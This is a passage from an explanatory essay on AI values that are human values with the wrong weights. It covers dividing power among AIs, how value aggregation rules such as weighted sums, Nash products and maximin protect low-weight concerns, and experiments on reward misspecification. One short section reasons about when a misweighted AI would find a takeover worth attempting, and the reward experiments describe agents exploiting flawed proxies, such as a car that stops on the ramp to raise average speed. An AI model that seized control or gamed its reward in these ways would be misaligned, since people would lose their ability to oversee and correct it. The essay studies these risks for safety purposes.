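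Dividing power can help much more when the AIs differ only in their weights. Suppose people have logarithmic values and want 100 units split evenly between A and B. They lose everything if a single linear AI puts all 100 units into its top concern. If ten such AIs control 10 units each, and six favour A while four favour B, then A gets 60 units and B gets 40. Although none of the AIs wanted a balance, this outcome is only as bad for these people as wasting about 2 units.

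Dividing power among ten AIs reduces the damage only if they err in different directions. If the same training gave all ten the same bias, they would do as much damage as one. Dividing power also doesn't protect something people care about if all ten leave it out. And it wouldn't help people who want happiness and beauty in the same place if each AI filled its own territory with only one of them.

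A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that population growth also fills the world with people whose values differ from one's own. Growth reduces each person's share of power, but the reader doubted that people would be better off, even in purely selfish terms, in a world of 800 million than in one of 8 billion. The reader granted that AIs could be different if they were warlike or naturally formed a coalition against humans. The comparison also depends on newcomers having some use for the people already there. Carlsmith is sympathetic to Yudkowsky's worry that people would have almost nothing to offer much more powerful AIs and no way to defend themselves.

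### Values and the motive for a takeover

Fragility is mainly a claim about what the future is worth once someone controls it. It explains less about why an AI would seize control. Even an AI that was nearly satisfied with a human-run future would gain from an easy and safe takeover. An AI with exactly the right values might also take over to pursue them more effectively, and the future would then keep its value even though people had lost control of it.

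Fragility matters more to the AI's decision when a takeover could fail, because the AI then has to consider how good a human-run future would be by its own standards. A paperclip maximizer would consider that future almost worthless, so it would attempt a takeover even with a very low chance of success.

An AI with reweighted human values has more to lose from attempting a takeover. The ratio-based guarantee works in both directions, so an AI whose proportions are wrong by at most a factor of two would value people's ideal future at least half as much as its own. If failure would leave it with nothing, a takeover would need at least an even chance of success to be worth trying. With a tenfold error, a chance slightly above 10 per cent could be enough. People could make cooperation more valuable to the AI by credibly promising it a share of the future.

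### Trade between people who want different things

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, suggests that rivals with different values may all expect to do better by bargaining than by fighting for total control. The gain depends on how the value they get grows with resources. Suppose two rivals each have an even chance of winning all 100 units of resources in a fight. A rival whose value grows linearly expects 50 from the fight, the same as from an even split, so compromise saves only what the fight would have wasted. A rival whose value grows with the square root of resources expects half of √100, or 5, from the fight, but gets √50, or about 7.1, from the split.

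The gains are larger when the two sides want different resources. In Forethought's example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter. Bob starts recycling, Annie stops littering in return, and both think the world has improved.

Groups that value different galaxies could also both gain by trading. Suppose one group wants a good life for people on Earth and throughout the Milky Way, and cares little about anywhere else. A second group wants as many happy beings as possible, and is content for them to live in even the most distant galaxies. Each group controls half of every one of the 20 billion galaxies within reach, and considers the other's use of them worthless. Without trade, each gets half of what it wants. If the first group trades its half of the other galaxies for the rest of the Milky Way, it gets everything it wants, and the second gets every galaxy but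 one.

The first group could make this trade even if it controlled only a millionth of all resources. Its share would equal about 20,000 galaxies, and it could offer nearly all of them in return for one. *Convergence and Compromise* uses a similar example to argue that even a small minority might get a near-best future by its own standards. This works because the minority's view is what *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* calls "easygoing", meaning it counts a wide range of futures as close to the best.

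When two groups share power, they gain more from trade if their weights are further apart. Suppose each group starts with half of the Milky Way and half of the distant galaxies, and the value it gets rises linearly with its share of each. If both give the Milky Way half the total weight, each scores 50 per cent, and no exchange can help one without harming the other. If the first group gives the Milky Way 90 per cent of the weight and the second gives it 10 per cent, the first can trade its distant galaxies for the second's half of the Milky Way, which raises both scores to 90 per cent.

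Groups could also trade because they differ in how soon they want resources or how much risk they accept, such as the risk that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. Superintelligent advisers might find many such trades and draw up contracts that neither side could break. Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes *Convergence and Compromise*, mostly describes people bargaining over claims to resources nobody has reached yet, before they settle space widely. Timing could affect the terms, because people who are easy to satisfy today may be left with only insatiable wants once they are rich.

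### When both sides want the same units

Trade helps less when both sides have linear values and can use the same resources equally well. Suppose one person values 2*a* + *b*, another values *a* + 2*b*, and each controls 50 units. If each puts all their units into their favourite concern, A and B get 50 each and both people score 150. They do fairly well because each also values what the other produces. But moving one unit from B to A raises the first person's score by 1 and lowers the second's by 1, so no such trade can help both.

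Both could gain from what Forethought calls a hybrid good, which serves two views with the same resources. Suppose a unit of resources can produce one step of A, one step of B, or 0.6 steps of each.

| Who decides | A and B | First person's score | Second person's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person alone | 100 and 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Second person alone | 0 and 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Each controls half, no deal | 50 and 50 | 150 | 150 |
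| Both agree on the hybrid | 60 and 60 | 180 | 180 |

Neither person would choose the hybrid if they had full control, but both prefer it to acting separately with half the resources. If the hybrid produced less than 0.5 steps of each, they would have no reason to make the deal.

Forethought gives the example of a society whose members are very blissful and very wise, which might satisfy both people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom. But it thinks people with linear views will seldom find such a compromise, because each view's most efficient use of resources is likely to be very specific.

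Similar values can be harder to reconcile than dissimilar ones. Two people who think worship matters most but worship different gods have little to trade. Either could more easily make a deal with an environmentalist. Forethought calls this the "narcissism of small differences". An AI whose values resembled ours might therefore have less reason to trade with us than one that wanted something quite different. But if the resemblance extended to details, we would also have less to fear from its control.

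### How threats undo the gains

Bargaining also creates opportunities for extortion. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice not at all, so she threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world would be better without her. If Alice gave animals a low weight instead of none, carrying out the threat would be somewhat bad by her own standards, but she might still threaten him if he had enough to offer.

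Even a few carried-out threats could destroy most of the future's value. Forethought considers a future in which such threats take up 1 per cent of resources. If the other 99 per cent goes to good things, and good and bad things count equally, the future is worth 99 − 1 = 98 per cent of the best possible. If bad things count 100 times as much, it is worth 99 − 100 = −1 per cent. Two people who differ only in how heavily they weight bad things could therefore disagree about whether this future is close to ideal or worse than extinction.

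Laws against blackmail might not prevent this. Forethought notes that they usually apply only to serious harms, and that existing legal systems allow some threats that destroy value. It isn't clear that groups with very different values could agree on which threats to outlaw.

If people can prevent such threats, Forethought expects trade to lead to a mostly great future on views that put a ceiling on value, but probably not on linear ones. If a small but meaningful share of resources goes into carrying out threats, it is optimistic only on views where value has a ceiling, good and bad things are combined before the ceiling applies, and bad things don't count much more than good ones. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, assuming humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. After considering the arguments about convergence and trade, he raised his estimate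 to between 5 and 10 per cent.

### Agents that have no reason to trade

Some agents might not want anything a trading partner could offer. In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith describes "locust-like" values, which favour consuming resources and expanding as fast as possible. An agent with such values might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. A paperclip maximizer could agree with its rivals to expand more slowly, because they would all have more resources left to use. An agent with locust-like values would refuse, because it has no other use for the resources.

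A commenter on the talk put the chance that defenders would have the advantage in space at about 80 per cent, and estimated that leaving locusts unchecked would lose only about 20 per cent of the future's value in expectation. A linear agent that cared about happiness but gave far more weight to rapid expansion might also behave like a locust, if keeping any resources for happiness slowed it down.

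An agent with total power has no need to trade, whatever it values. In the table, the first person would accept 180 if the alternative were 150, but not if she could take 200. Taking 200 would leave the second person with 100, the same as he would get under an AI with the first person's weights. For this reason, Forethought lists concentrated power among the things that could prevent a mostly great future. A majority can have a similar effect by banning something that it cares little about but a minority values highly.

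A dictator might still be generous if she valued other people getting what they wanted. Some readers told Forethought that they expected to want this after reflection, especially for people who are similar to them now. Forethought doubts that they can count on it, because by then both they and those people might have changed beyond recognition. It says that expecting other people to end up with values like one's own is like a six-year-old being sure that a classmate will be their best friend forever.

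## Which ways of combining values protect those with low weight?

When groups share power, each can spend its own resources on what it values, even if the others care little about it. A single AI could treat its concerns in a similar way if it didn't just add them up. How well a minor concern is protected can depend more on the aggregation rule, which combines several concerns into one ranking of outcomes, than on the concern's weight.

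### One case under different rules

Suppose again that an AI divides 100 units between A and B and weights A 10 to 1 over B. Each unit raises the concern it goes to by one step. A gets *a* units and B gets *b*. The last column of the table gives the resource-equivalent loss for people who weight A and B equally and have logarithmic values, and so want an even split.

| Rule | What the AI does | Units for B | Loss |
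|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Maximizes 10*a* + *b* | 0 | 100% |
| Weighted sum of square roots | Maximizes 10√*a* + √*b* | 0.99 | 80% |
| Weighted product | Maximizes *a*^10 × *b* | 9.1 | 42.5% |
| Weighted sum with a floor | Maximizes 10*a* + *b*, with *b* at least 20 | 20 | 20% |
| Maximin | Maximizes the smaller of *a* and *b* | 50 | 0% |
| Weighted lottery | Gives A everything with probability 10/11, and B everything with probability 1/11 | 0 or 100 | 100% either way |

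Under the weighted sum, moving a unit from B to A always adds 9 to the score, so the AI gives B nothing. Taking the square root of each concern's units before weighting them gives each concern diminishing returns, and the AI then divides the units 100 to 1, in proportion to the squares of the weights.

The weighted product is zero if B gets nothing, so the AI always gives B something. Raising *b* by 1 per cent raises the score by 1 per cent, while raising *a* by 1 per cent raises it by about 10 per cent. At the best split, the AI can't gain by moving a small amount of resources from one concern to the other, so *a* is ten times *b*. Each concern's share of the resources equals its share of the total weight. When outcomes are certain, the product ranks them the same way as a weighted sum of logarithms. Economists call the product the weighted Nash product, after the mathematician John Nash,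 who used a product to describe fair bargains.

The units also don't affect which split has the highest product. If B is measured in units a tenth as large, every possible split scores ten times as high, so the AI still chooses the same one.

Maximin raises the lowest level as far as possible. Whenever A has more than B, moving a unit to B raises the lower of the two, so the AI stops only at 50 each. It would do the same if it weighted A a million to one, because the rule ignores weights. Multiplying each level by its weight would favor B, the less important concern. The AI would then maximize the smaller of 10*a* and *b*, which are equal when B has ten times as much as A, so B would get 90.9 units. Dividing each level by its weight gives B 9.1 units. Unlike the product, maximin depends on the units of measurement. If B is measured in units a tenth as large, its level appears ten times as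 high, and B gets 9.1 of the original units instead of 50.

A variant called leximin breaks ties by comparing the second-lowest level, then the third-lowest, and so on. Suppose nothing could raise B above 5. An AI that follows maximin would have no reason to raise A above 5, and might leave 90 units unused. An AI that follows leximin would put 95 units into A.

Both rules ignore the size of the gains and losses, so an AI would give up any amount of A to raise B very slightly when B is lower. Soft versions are less strict. Skalse and Abate define a soft maximum as a weighted average of the levels, where the weight of a concern at level *J* is proportional to *e*^(α*J*). The larger α is, the closer the average is to the highest level. Putting a minus sign before α gives a soft minimum, in which low levels count most. These soft versions are also smooth, which is useful because the method Skalse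 and Abate outline for learning rules of this kind works for smooth rules.

In the case with 100 units, this soft minimum is still highest at an even split. But raising A can lower the score even when B stays the same. If α is 1 and B is stuck at 0, the score is 0.27 when A is at 1 but only 0.03 when A is at 5, because B then gets almost all of the weight in the average. An AI maximizing this score would hold A down even though raising it would harm nothing.

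Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas explored other soft rules in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (2021). Their later tests included a rule called SFELLA, which is conservative and loss-averse but responds more to rewards than an earlier rule called MORE. In one simulation, an agent foraged for resources, including a new one that its work didn't deplete. With SFELLA, it collected more of the new resource and gave up very little of the old one.

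They also found that SFELLA avoided some problems that thresholds can cause. A floor is a threshold. In the table, it protects B whatever B's weight, and the AI gives B exactly 20 units because every further unit scores higher when spent on A. But five concerns with floors of 20 would use the whole budget, and a sixth would make the floors impossible to meet. *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important in AI Safety Research* suggests a more flexible arrangement, in which safety objectives limit the pursuit of performance but the AI can still make cautious trades among them.

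A weighted lottery gives B an average of 9.1 units, the same as the product, but B gets nothing ten times out of eleven. Many small lotteries are much safer for B. If the AI draws separately for each of the 100 units, B still gets 9.1 on average, and its chance of getting nothing falls to about 1 in 14,000.

### Parliaments and shares of resources

Philosophers have studied similar rules for people who don't know which moral theory is right. The weight on each theory is the person's credence in it, meaning how probable they think it is. The standard proposal is to add up how good each option is according to each theory, weighted by credence, and choose the option with the highest total.

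Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, propose an imaginary parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates negotiate and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. Even a large majority therefore has a reason to bargain with a small minority, whose preferred option could otherwise win.

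In one of Newberry and Ord's examples, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40 per cent credence in a theory that counts only human welfare and favours the pie. She has 30 per cent credence in one that counts pigs but not clams, 10 per cent in one that counts all animals, and 20 per cent in one that forbids pork. If she follows the theory she finds most plausible, she orders the pie. If she picks the option most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine. Newberry and Ord think a parliament of delegates representing these theories would probably choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. This is the option favoured by the theory that counts all animals, which has only a tenth of the delegates.

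They admit that a lottery could pick an option that nearly everyone rejects. To prevent this, they suggest that delegates negotiate as if a lottery will decide the outcome, but that the option with the most votes wins. This fix could remove the protection in the case with 100 units. Suppose ten delegates represent A and one represents B, and each values every unit of its concern equally. A split of 90.9 to 9.1 is then worth as much to each of them as the lottery, so they have no reason to agree on it. If they each vote for their own concern instead, A gets all 100 units.

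Another approach gives each theory its own share of the resources. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* describes a donor with 60 per cent credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40 per cent in one that favours future generations. Under each theory, a dollar does five times as much good for the favoured cause as for the other. If *h* per cent of the money goes to health, the result scores 100 + 4*h* under the first theory and 500 − 4*h* under the second. The weighted sum is 260 + 0.8*h*, so a donor who maximizes it gives everything to health. Lloyd would instead have the donor spend 60 per cent of the money according to the first theory and 40 per cent according to the second.

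Giving each value its own share of resources can be wasteful, because the shares can cancel each other out. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, imagine a donor torn between a theory that favours more births and one that favours fewer. If she gives half her money to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, the number of births doesn't change. She could instead buy malaria nets, which both theories count as good. Suppose each theory assigns 10 to spending everything on its favourite charity, −10 to spending everything on the opposing charity, and 3 to spending everything on nets. Splitting the money between the two charities scores 0 on each theory and buying nets scores 3, so a bargain between them would put all the money into nets. An AI that divided its resources among its concerns would need to make such bargains internally,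 or it could waste resources on concerns that work against each other.

Some decisions also can't be divided between values. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the example of whether to push a man in front of a trolley to save two others. One can only push him or not, so the choice can't satisfy just 10 per cent of a moral theory.

### Does rationality require a weighted sum?

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to rule out most of the protective rules. It relies on the axioms of expected utility, which are conditions on how a rational agent ranks gambles. An agent that meets them acts as if it scores each outcome and chooses the gamble with the highest average score. Harsanyi assumed that each member of a group meets the axioms, that the group does too, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. He showed that the group's score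 must then be a weighted sum of the members' scores.

In the case with 100 units and members A and B, suppose that each concern ranks gambles by its average level. An even split gives both concerns the same average level as a coin toss that decides which of them gets all 100 units. The two options therefore rank equally on both concerns, so by Harsanyi's last condition the AI must be indifferent between them. The coin toss's score is the average of the scores of its two results, so neither the toss nor the even split can score higher than both giving everything to A and giving everything to B.

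One reply is that people who value beauty may prefer a world with half the possible beauty to a coin toss between a world full of it and a world with none. If their values are logarithmic, they will strongly prefer the certain half, and this breaks none of the axioms. Harsanyi's theorem then gives a weighted sum of logarithms, which splits the 100 units as the product does. When a concern is for an amount of something, the theorem therefore doesn't settle how fast value levels off as the amount grows. It has more force when the members are people or moral theories that already have attitudes to risk.

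Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, goes further and rejects one of the axioms, independence, which requires that adding the same chance of a third outcome to two options never changes which is better. He uses the term "geometric rationality" for a group of methods, including Nash bargaining, that tend to maximize the average logarithm of something instead of its plain average.

His example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and because Bob's preference is stronger, they would choose Boston. Then Bob learns that he has an 80 per cent chance of a job in California, which would suit him far better than either city and would be no better for Alice than Boston. They agree to move to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't, because Bob already does well on average. This violates independence, since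 the chance of California has reversed their choice between Atlanta and Boston. If the job fell through and someone offered to let them switch to Boston for a penny, they would refuse, because they would still think the original plan was fair.

Critics replied that both might be better off with a kind of insurance, in which the couple plan to move to Boston if the job falls through and Bob compensates Alice. Garrabrant assumes that no efficient compensation is possible, which is plausible for a decision as large as where to live. Another critic argued that the couple can satisfy all the axioms if their score for each city depends on whether Bob was offered the job. This would make their choice consistent, but the score would then have to include their idea of fairness.

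In an older example, one AI wants at least 60 per cent of the universe to become paperclips, and another wants at least 60 per cent to become staples. If they merge into a single AI that maximizes the sum of their scores, it will pursue whichever goal is slightly more likely to succeed and ignore the other, so the AI with the less likely goal would refuse to merge. They could solve this by tossing a coin and then building an AI that pursues only the winner's goal. Agents that want a fair merger may therefore have good reason not to combine their values in a weighted sum.

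How a product treats gambles depends on whether the AI multiplies scores before or after averaging them over the possible outcomes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, multiply the theories' average scores. In the case with 100 units, this gives a guaranteed split of 90.9 to 9.1 the same score as a lottery that gives A everything with probability 10/11. They doubt that people who like to split their donations between two charities would be just as happy to toss a weighted coin for the whole amount.

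The difference is large for B, because the lottery leaves it with nothing in ten cases out of eleven. An AI that multiplied the actual levels in each outcome and then averaged the products would avoid the lottery, because both of its outcomes leave one concern at zero and so score zero. This version also satisfies the expected utility axioms.

### Where should zero be?

Multiplying levels requires a zero point for each concern. If both levels could be negative, −2 × −3 would score 6 and beat 2 × 2, so the rule has to exclude negative levels. In bargaining theory, zero is what each side gets if talks fail. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* points out that simply multiplying the two sides' scores assumes that this fallback is worth nothing to either side. An AI's concerns have no such fallback, so its designers have to choose the zero points.

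The choice of zero can determine whether a group with a low weight gets anything. Suppose designers place the zero for B 10 steps lower, so the AI maximizes *a*^10 × (*b* + 10). When A has all 100 units, moving one unit to B multiplies the second factor by 1.1 and the first by about 0.904. This lowers the score to 99.5 per cent of its previous value, so the AI gives B nothing. If the designers instead guarantee B 5 units and count only what it gets above that, B receives those 5 units plus an eleventh of the other 95, or about 13.6 in total.

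Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several zero points for moral theories, including the worst available outcome for each theory, the average result of choosing by lottery which theory decides, and doing nothing. None of these is clearly right. If the zero point is the worst available outcome, a terrible option can affect the choice between good ones.

In their example, a grant-maker considers two theories, one that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. Suppose he gives them equal weight. The first number in each pair below is the score under the first theory.

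| Project | Scores by the two theories | Product without the rat study | Product with the rat study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 and 10 | 0 × 10 = 0 | 60 × 10 = 600 |
| Disease eradication | 15 and 9 | 5 × 9 = 45 | 65 × 9 = 585 |
| Leaflets that promote veganism | 20 and 0 | 10 × 0 = 0 | 70 × 0 = 0 |
| Painful research on rats | −50 and 0 | Not available | 0 × 0 = 0 |

Without the rat study, the worst available score is 10 by the first theory and 0 by the second, and disease eradication has the highest product of gains above those scores. Adding the rat study lowers the first theory's worst score to −50, which gives cash the highest product, even though nobody wanted to fund the rat study. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest avoiding this by looking for the worst outcome only among options on the Pareto frontier, which excludes the rat study.

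The product also gives less to a concern whose value levels off faster. If the value of B grows with the square root of its units while the value of A stays linear, B gets 4.8 units instead of 9.1. Lloyd makes a similar objection to using the product for moral theories. In his example, a theory with 60 per cent credence gets only half the money under one version of the bargaining approach because it is more risk-averse than its rival. He sees no reason why risk aversion should reduce a theory's share.

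### What counts as one concern?

The result of maximin depends on how designers divide the concerns. If A is happiness and they divide it into joy and satisfaction, each needing its own resources, the AI has to keep three levels equal instead of two, and B's share falls from 50 units to 33. If they divide A into ten parts, B gets 9.1 units, as it would under the product. Listing A twice under different names would change nothing, because the same units would raise both entries.

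There is no agreed list of human concerns, so maximin could give very different results for the same values depending on how those values are listed. Lloyd mentions a similar effect among investors, who often put four fifths of their savings into bonds when their provider offers four bond funds and one stock fund, and four fifths into stocks when it offers four stock funds and one bond fund.

The product avoids this problem if the weights are divided along with the concerns. If A's weight of 10 is split into 5 for each half, the two halves together get 90.9 units and B still gets 9.1. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this as an advantage of the bargaining approach. But if each half kept the full weight of 10, B would get only 4.8 units.

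The result can also depend on whether decisions are taken separately or together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person to save two, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of extinction. She has equal credence in two theories. On one, extinction matters most, and killing one person to save two is slightly better than refusing. On the other, not killing matters most, and helping homeless people is slightly better than reducing the risk of extinction. If Jenny applies the product to each decision separately, with zero at each theory's worst outcome, she should toss a coin for each, and the average result is worth 0 on both theories. If she treats the decisions as one, she should refuse to kill and fund work on extinction, a combination worth 9 out of 10 on both theories.

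A powerful AI that treated each decision separately could therefore miss good compromises. An AI that considered the whole future at once would find them, but only if it could compare an enormous number of plans. Newberry and Ord raise the same difficulty for parliaments. They add that majority preferences can be cyclic. With three equal groups of delegates, one majority can prefer X to Y, another Y to Z, and another Z to X.

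Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that the weighted sum is better than the product for moral uncertainty. They object mainly to how the product treats gambles and to its dependence on how someone divides up decisions. Both objections are weaker against an AI that multiplies actual levels and evaluates the future as a whole.

### Protecting concerns that don't deserve it

Under maximin, one concern that is hard to satisfy can use up nearly all the resources. Suppose a unit of resources still raises A by 1 step but raises B by only a hundredth of a step. To make the levels equal, the AI puts about 99 units into B and 1 into A, and both end up at about 0.99. It gives up 99 steps of A to gain less than one step of B. *Minimax as an approach to reduced impact AI* describes the same problem for an AI that tries to do well by several candidate sets of values. If one set is much harder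 to satisfy than the rest, the AI devotes more resources to it and neglects the others. A commenter suggested using a soft minimum instead.

*Super-Nash Performance* (2019) objects that maximin also doesn't address how to use limited resources effectively, because putting extra resources into medical research and technology could save more lives in the future. The product is less vulnerable to concerns that take many resources to satisfy because, like a sum of logarithms, it gives B 9.1 units regardless of B's yield. If a unit of resources raises B by only a hundredth of a step, a floor of 20 steps would take 2,000 units, far more than the AI has, but a floor of 20 units of resources would still be possible.

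A low weight can also be correct. Suppose B is a trivial concern, such as keeping lawns tidy, and people with logarithmic values really do give A 1,000 times as much weight. An AI that used maximin would still spend half of all resources on lawns, which those people would consider about as bad as wasting that half. Maximin ignores the weights, which show which concerns are trivial.

The product uses the weights, but it can still do harm if the AI gives even a little weight to something terrible. Suppose that cruelty has a trillionth of the total weight and needs its own share of the 20 billion galaxies within reach. The AI would devote about 2 billion stars to cruelty, as many as it would give people if concern for them had the same weight. Under a weighted sum, neither concern would get anything unless serving it took almost no resources away from the others.

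One reply is that cruelty lowers happiness directly, as well as competing with it for resources. If suffering counted heavily enough against happiness, the AI could lower its score by creating the victims and would have a reason to leave those stars alone. Designers could also restrict floors or other protections to a list of worthwhile concerns. But they would then have to know which concerns belong on the list and how much protection each deserves, which is much of what they were trying to avoid specifying.

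### The AI has to learn the rule too

An AI that is meant to use a product or maximin has to learn that rule, and an error in the rule can remove the protection it provides. Everyday choices provide little evidence about how fast returns diminish, so they would also provide little evidence about whether the rule is a product or a sum. Maximin would be easier to detect. If A and B have equal weights and each have 100 units, moving 5 units from B to A leaves the sum unchanged and lowers the product by only 0.25 per cent, but it lowers the minimum by 5 per cent.

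The standard kind of reward in reinforcement learning makes it harder to protect values with low weight because, as Skalse and Abate proved, it can combine objectives only in ways that a weighted sum can. In most environments where rules that protect these values differ from a weighted sum, designers would need a different training method.

No rule helps a concern that the AI has omitted. An AI that knows only about A will give it all 100 units, whether it maximizes a sum, a product or the lowest level on its list. A parliament has no delegates for a theory nobody has thought of, and a lottery never picks it. A floor can protect a concern that the AI would otherwise ignore, but only if the AI correctly understands what the floor is meant to protect.

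## What happens when AI systems are trained with the wrong weights?

Researchers can train an AI on a reward with the wrong weights and measure how much true value it loses. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports early experiments of this kind and compares wrong weights with other errors in the reward.

### Nine flawed rewards in four simulations

Pan and colleagues tested agents on four tasks: driving cars among simulated human drivers, setting social-distancing rules during an epidemic, flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid, and giving insulin to a patient with diabetes. For each task, they defined a true reward, trained agents on a flawed proxy, and scored them by the true reward. To vary the agents' capability, they changed the number of parameters in the agents' neural networks by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand.

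Four of the nine proxies included the right considerations but weighted them wrongly. The other five used the wrong concept to measure something or measured it over too small an area. The table shows whether larger agents earned less true reward and, if so, whether the drop came suddenly at a certain size.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Type of error | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
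| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed in place of journey time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalizes harm to health too little | Weights | No | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Concept | Yes | Yes |
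| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | Concept | No | No |
| Diabetes | Uses health risk in place of treatment cost | Concept | Yes | No |

Larger agents did worse under one of the four misweightings and four of the five other errors. This fits the view that reweighting is the milder kind of error, but nine hand-made proxies are a small sample, and some of the errors may have been larger than others.

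Two further results from the same experiments make the misweightings look less safe. In Riverraid, making the agent larger did no harm, but when it was trained for longer, the true reward rose with the proxy at first and then fell. Pan and colleagues also built a benchmark for detecting bad agents, for which one of them labelled each agent by comparing its true reward with that of other agents. The label was "problematic" for 7 of 10 agents under one misweighted traffic reward and 9 of 12 under the other, although only one of those rewards counts as harmful in the table.

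### Why harm can appear suddenly

The clearest shift in behaviour came when agents were rewarded for average speed instead of journey time. Small agents let their car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger agents stopped the car on the ramp. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 10 metres per second and would slow to 9 to let one more car in. If it merges, all 21 cars average 9. If it stays on the ramp, the average is 200/21, about 9.5, but its passengers never arrive. This reward measures the wrong thing, since speed is only a sign of what people want from a road.

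Wrong weights can also cause a sudden drop in true reward as an agent becomes more capable. Suppose each lane change should lower a driving agent's reward by 1, but the proxy subtracts only 0.1. An agent that gains 0.05 in journey time from each change stays in its lane. A better driver that gains 0.2 changes lanes whenever it can, and each change lowers the true reward by 0.8. Anyone watching the weaker driver would have seen nothing wrong. The limit on the loss from a reweighting still holds, but a more capable agent can find options that bring the loss closer to that limit.

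The epidemic agent's reward omitted political cost, although Pan and colleagues class this error as a wrong concept. Larger agents imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. They did well on everything the proxy included, but a public that saw few signs of infection might have resented the early rules. The diabetes proxy similarly left out the price of insulin. Larger agents lowered the patient's risk by giving more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. Pan and colleagues used prices of $1,350 a visit and $0.32 a unit, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin.

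Players score points in Riverraid by destroying enemies. When agents were penalized for shooting, the larger ones that learned to avoid it still scored points by passing checkpoints, and they survived for much longer. Whether a wrong reward does harm depends on which outcomes an agent can reach, and the agents in these experiments could reach few. The epidemic agent, for example, could only raise, lower or keep the level of restrictions. The experiments are good evidence that harm can appear abruptly as agents improve, but they can't show how much damage the same traffic weights would do in a system that could redesign the roads.

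### When one reward dominates the sum

Developers often train language models on several rewards at once, such as one for correct answers and another for short ones. In a popular method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of responses to the same question. The training program scores each response, subtracts the group's average, and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary. Training then makes responses with above-average scores more likely. With several rewards, developers usually add them up with fixed weights before the program calculates the average and standard deviation.

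A reward's influence on training may not match the weight developers give it. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting sheet music into programs, points out that rewards with high variance can dominate the total reward even when other rewards have substantial weights. If two rewards have equal weights, but one typically varies by 3 points between responses and the other by 0.3, the first has ten times as much influence on which responses the training favours.

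*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) instead normalizes each reward separately and then adds the results. This also preserves information that GRPO loses. Suppose the model writes two responses, there are two pass-or-fail rewards, and the first response fails both. GRPO gives the responses −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second passes one or both, whereas GDPO gives them −1.41 and 1.41 if the second passes both.

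Liu and colleagues tested GRPO and GDPO on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, while training it to use software tools. The reward for correctness ran from −3 to 3, and the reward for the right format was 0 or 1. Averaged over five runs, the model used the right format 76 per cent of the time after GRPO and 81 per cent after GDPO. They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. Accuracy barely changed, but use of the right format fell from 5 per cent before training to zero. They attribute this to unstable training, so it isn't certain that the wider range of the correctness reward was the cause.

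Normalizing each reward separately can also distort the weights. If responses hardly differ in some trivial respect, dividing that reward by its tiny standard deviation makes those differences count as much as large differences in something important.

### Why changing the weight may do little

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics problems, with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens (very roughly 3,000 words). The table gives results on AIME, a difficult American competition. In the last two rows, the model gets the point for length only if its answer is also correct.

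| Training | Correct answers | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, rewards added | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, rewards added | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length counts only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length counts only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

When the accuracy and length rewards were simply added, the model became much briefer and somewhat less accurate. A developer who cared more about accuracy might lower the weight on length, but cutting it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 1.3 percentage points. The model clearly started to write longer responses only when the weight was cut to 0.25. Liu and colleagues explain that a model tends to maximize whichever reward is easier to get, almost regardless of the weights.

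Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct answer and *w* points for a short one. On a hard problem, a long attempt has a 30 per cent chance of being right and a short attempt has a 10 per cent chance, so the long attempt earns 0.3 on average and the short one earns 0.1 + *w*. The short attempt earns more whenever *w* is above 0.2. Halving *w* from 1 to 0.5 therefore still favours the short attempt, because the reward for length is certain, while a long attempt raises the chance of being right by only 20 percentage points.

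If length counts only when the answer is correct, a short wrong answer earns nothing. The short attempt then earns 0.1 × (1 + *w*), which is at most 0.2 for weights up to 1, so the long attempt is better at all these weights. With this rule, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong responses, as a developer would expect. Much of the original fault was therefore in the form of the reward, which gave credit for brevity even when the answer was wrong.

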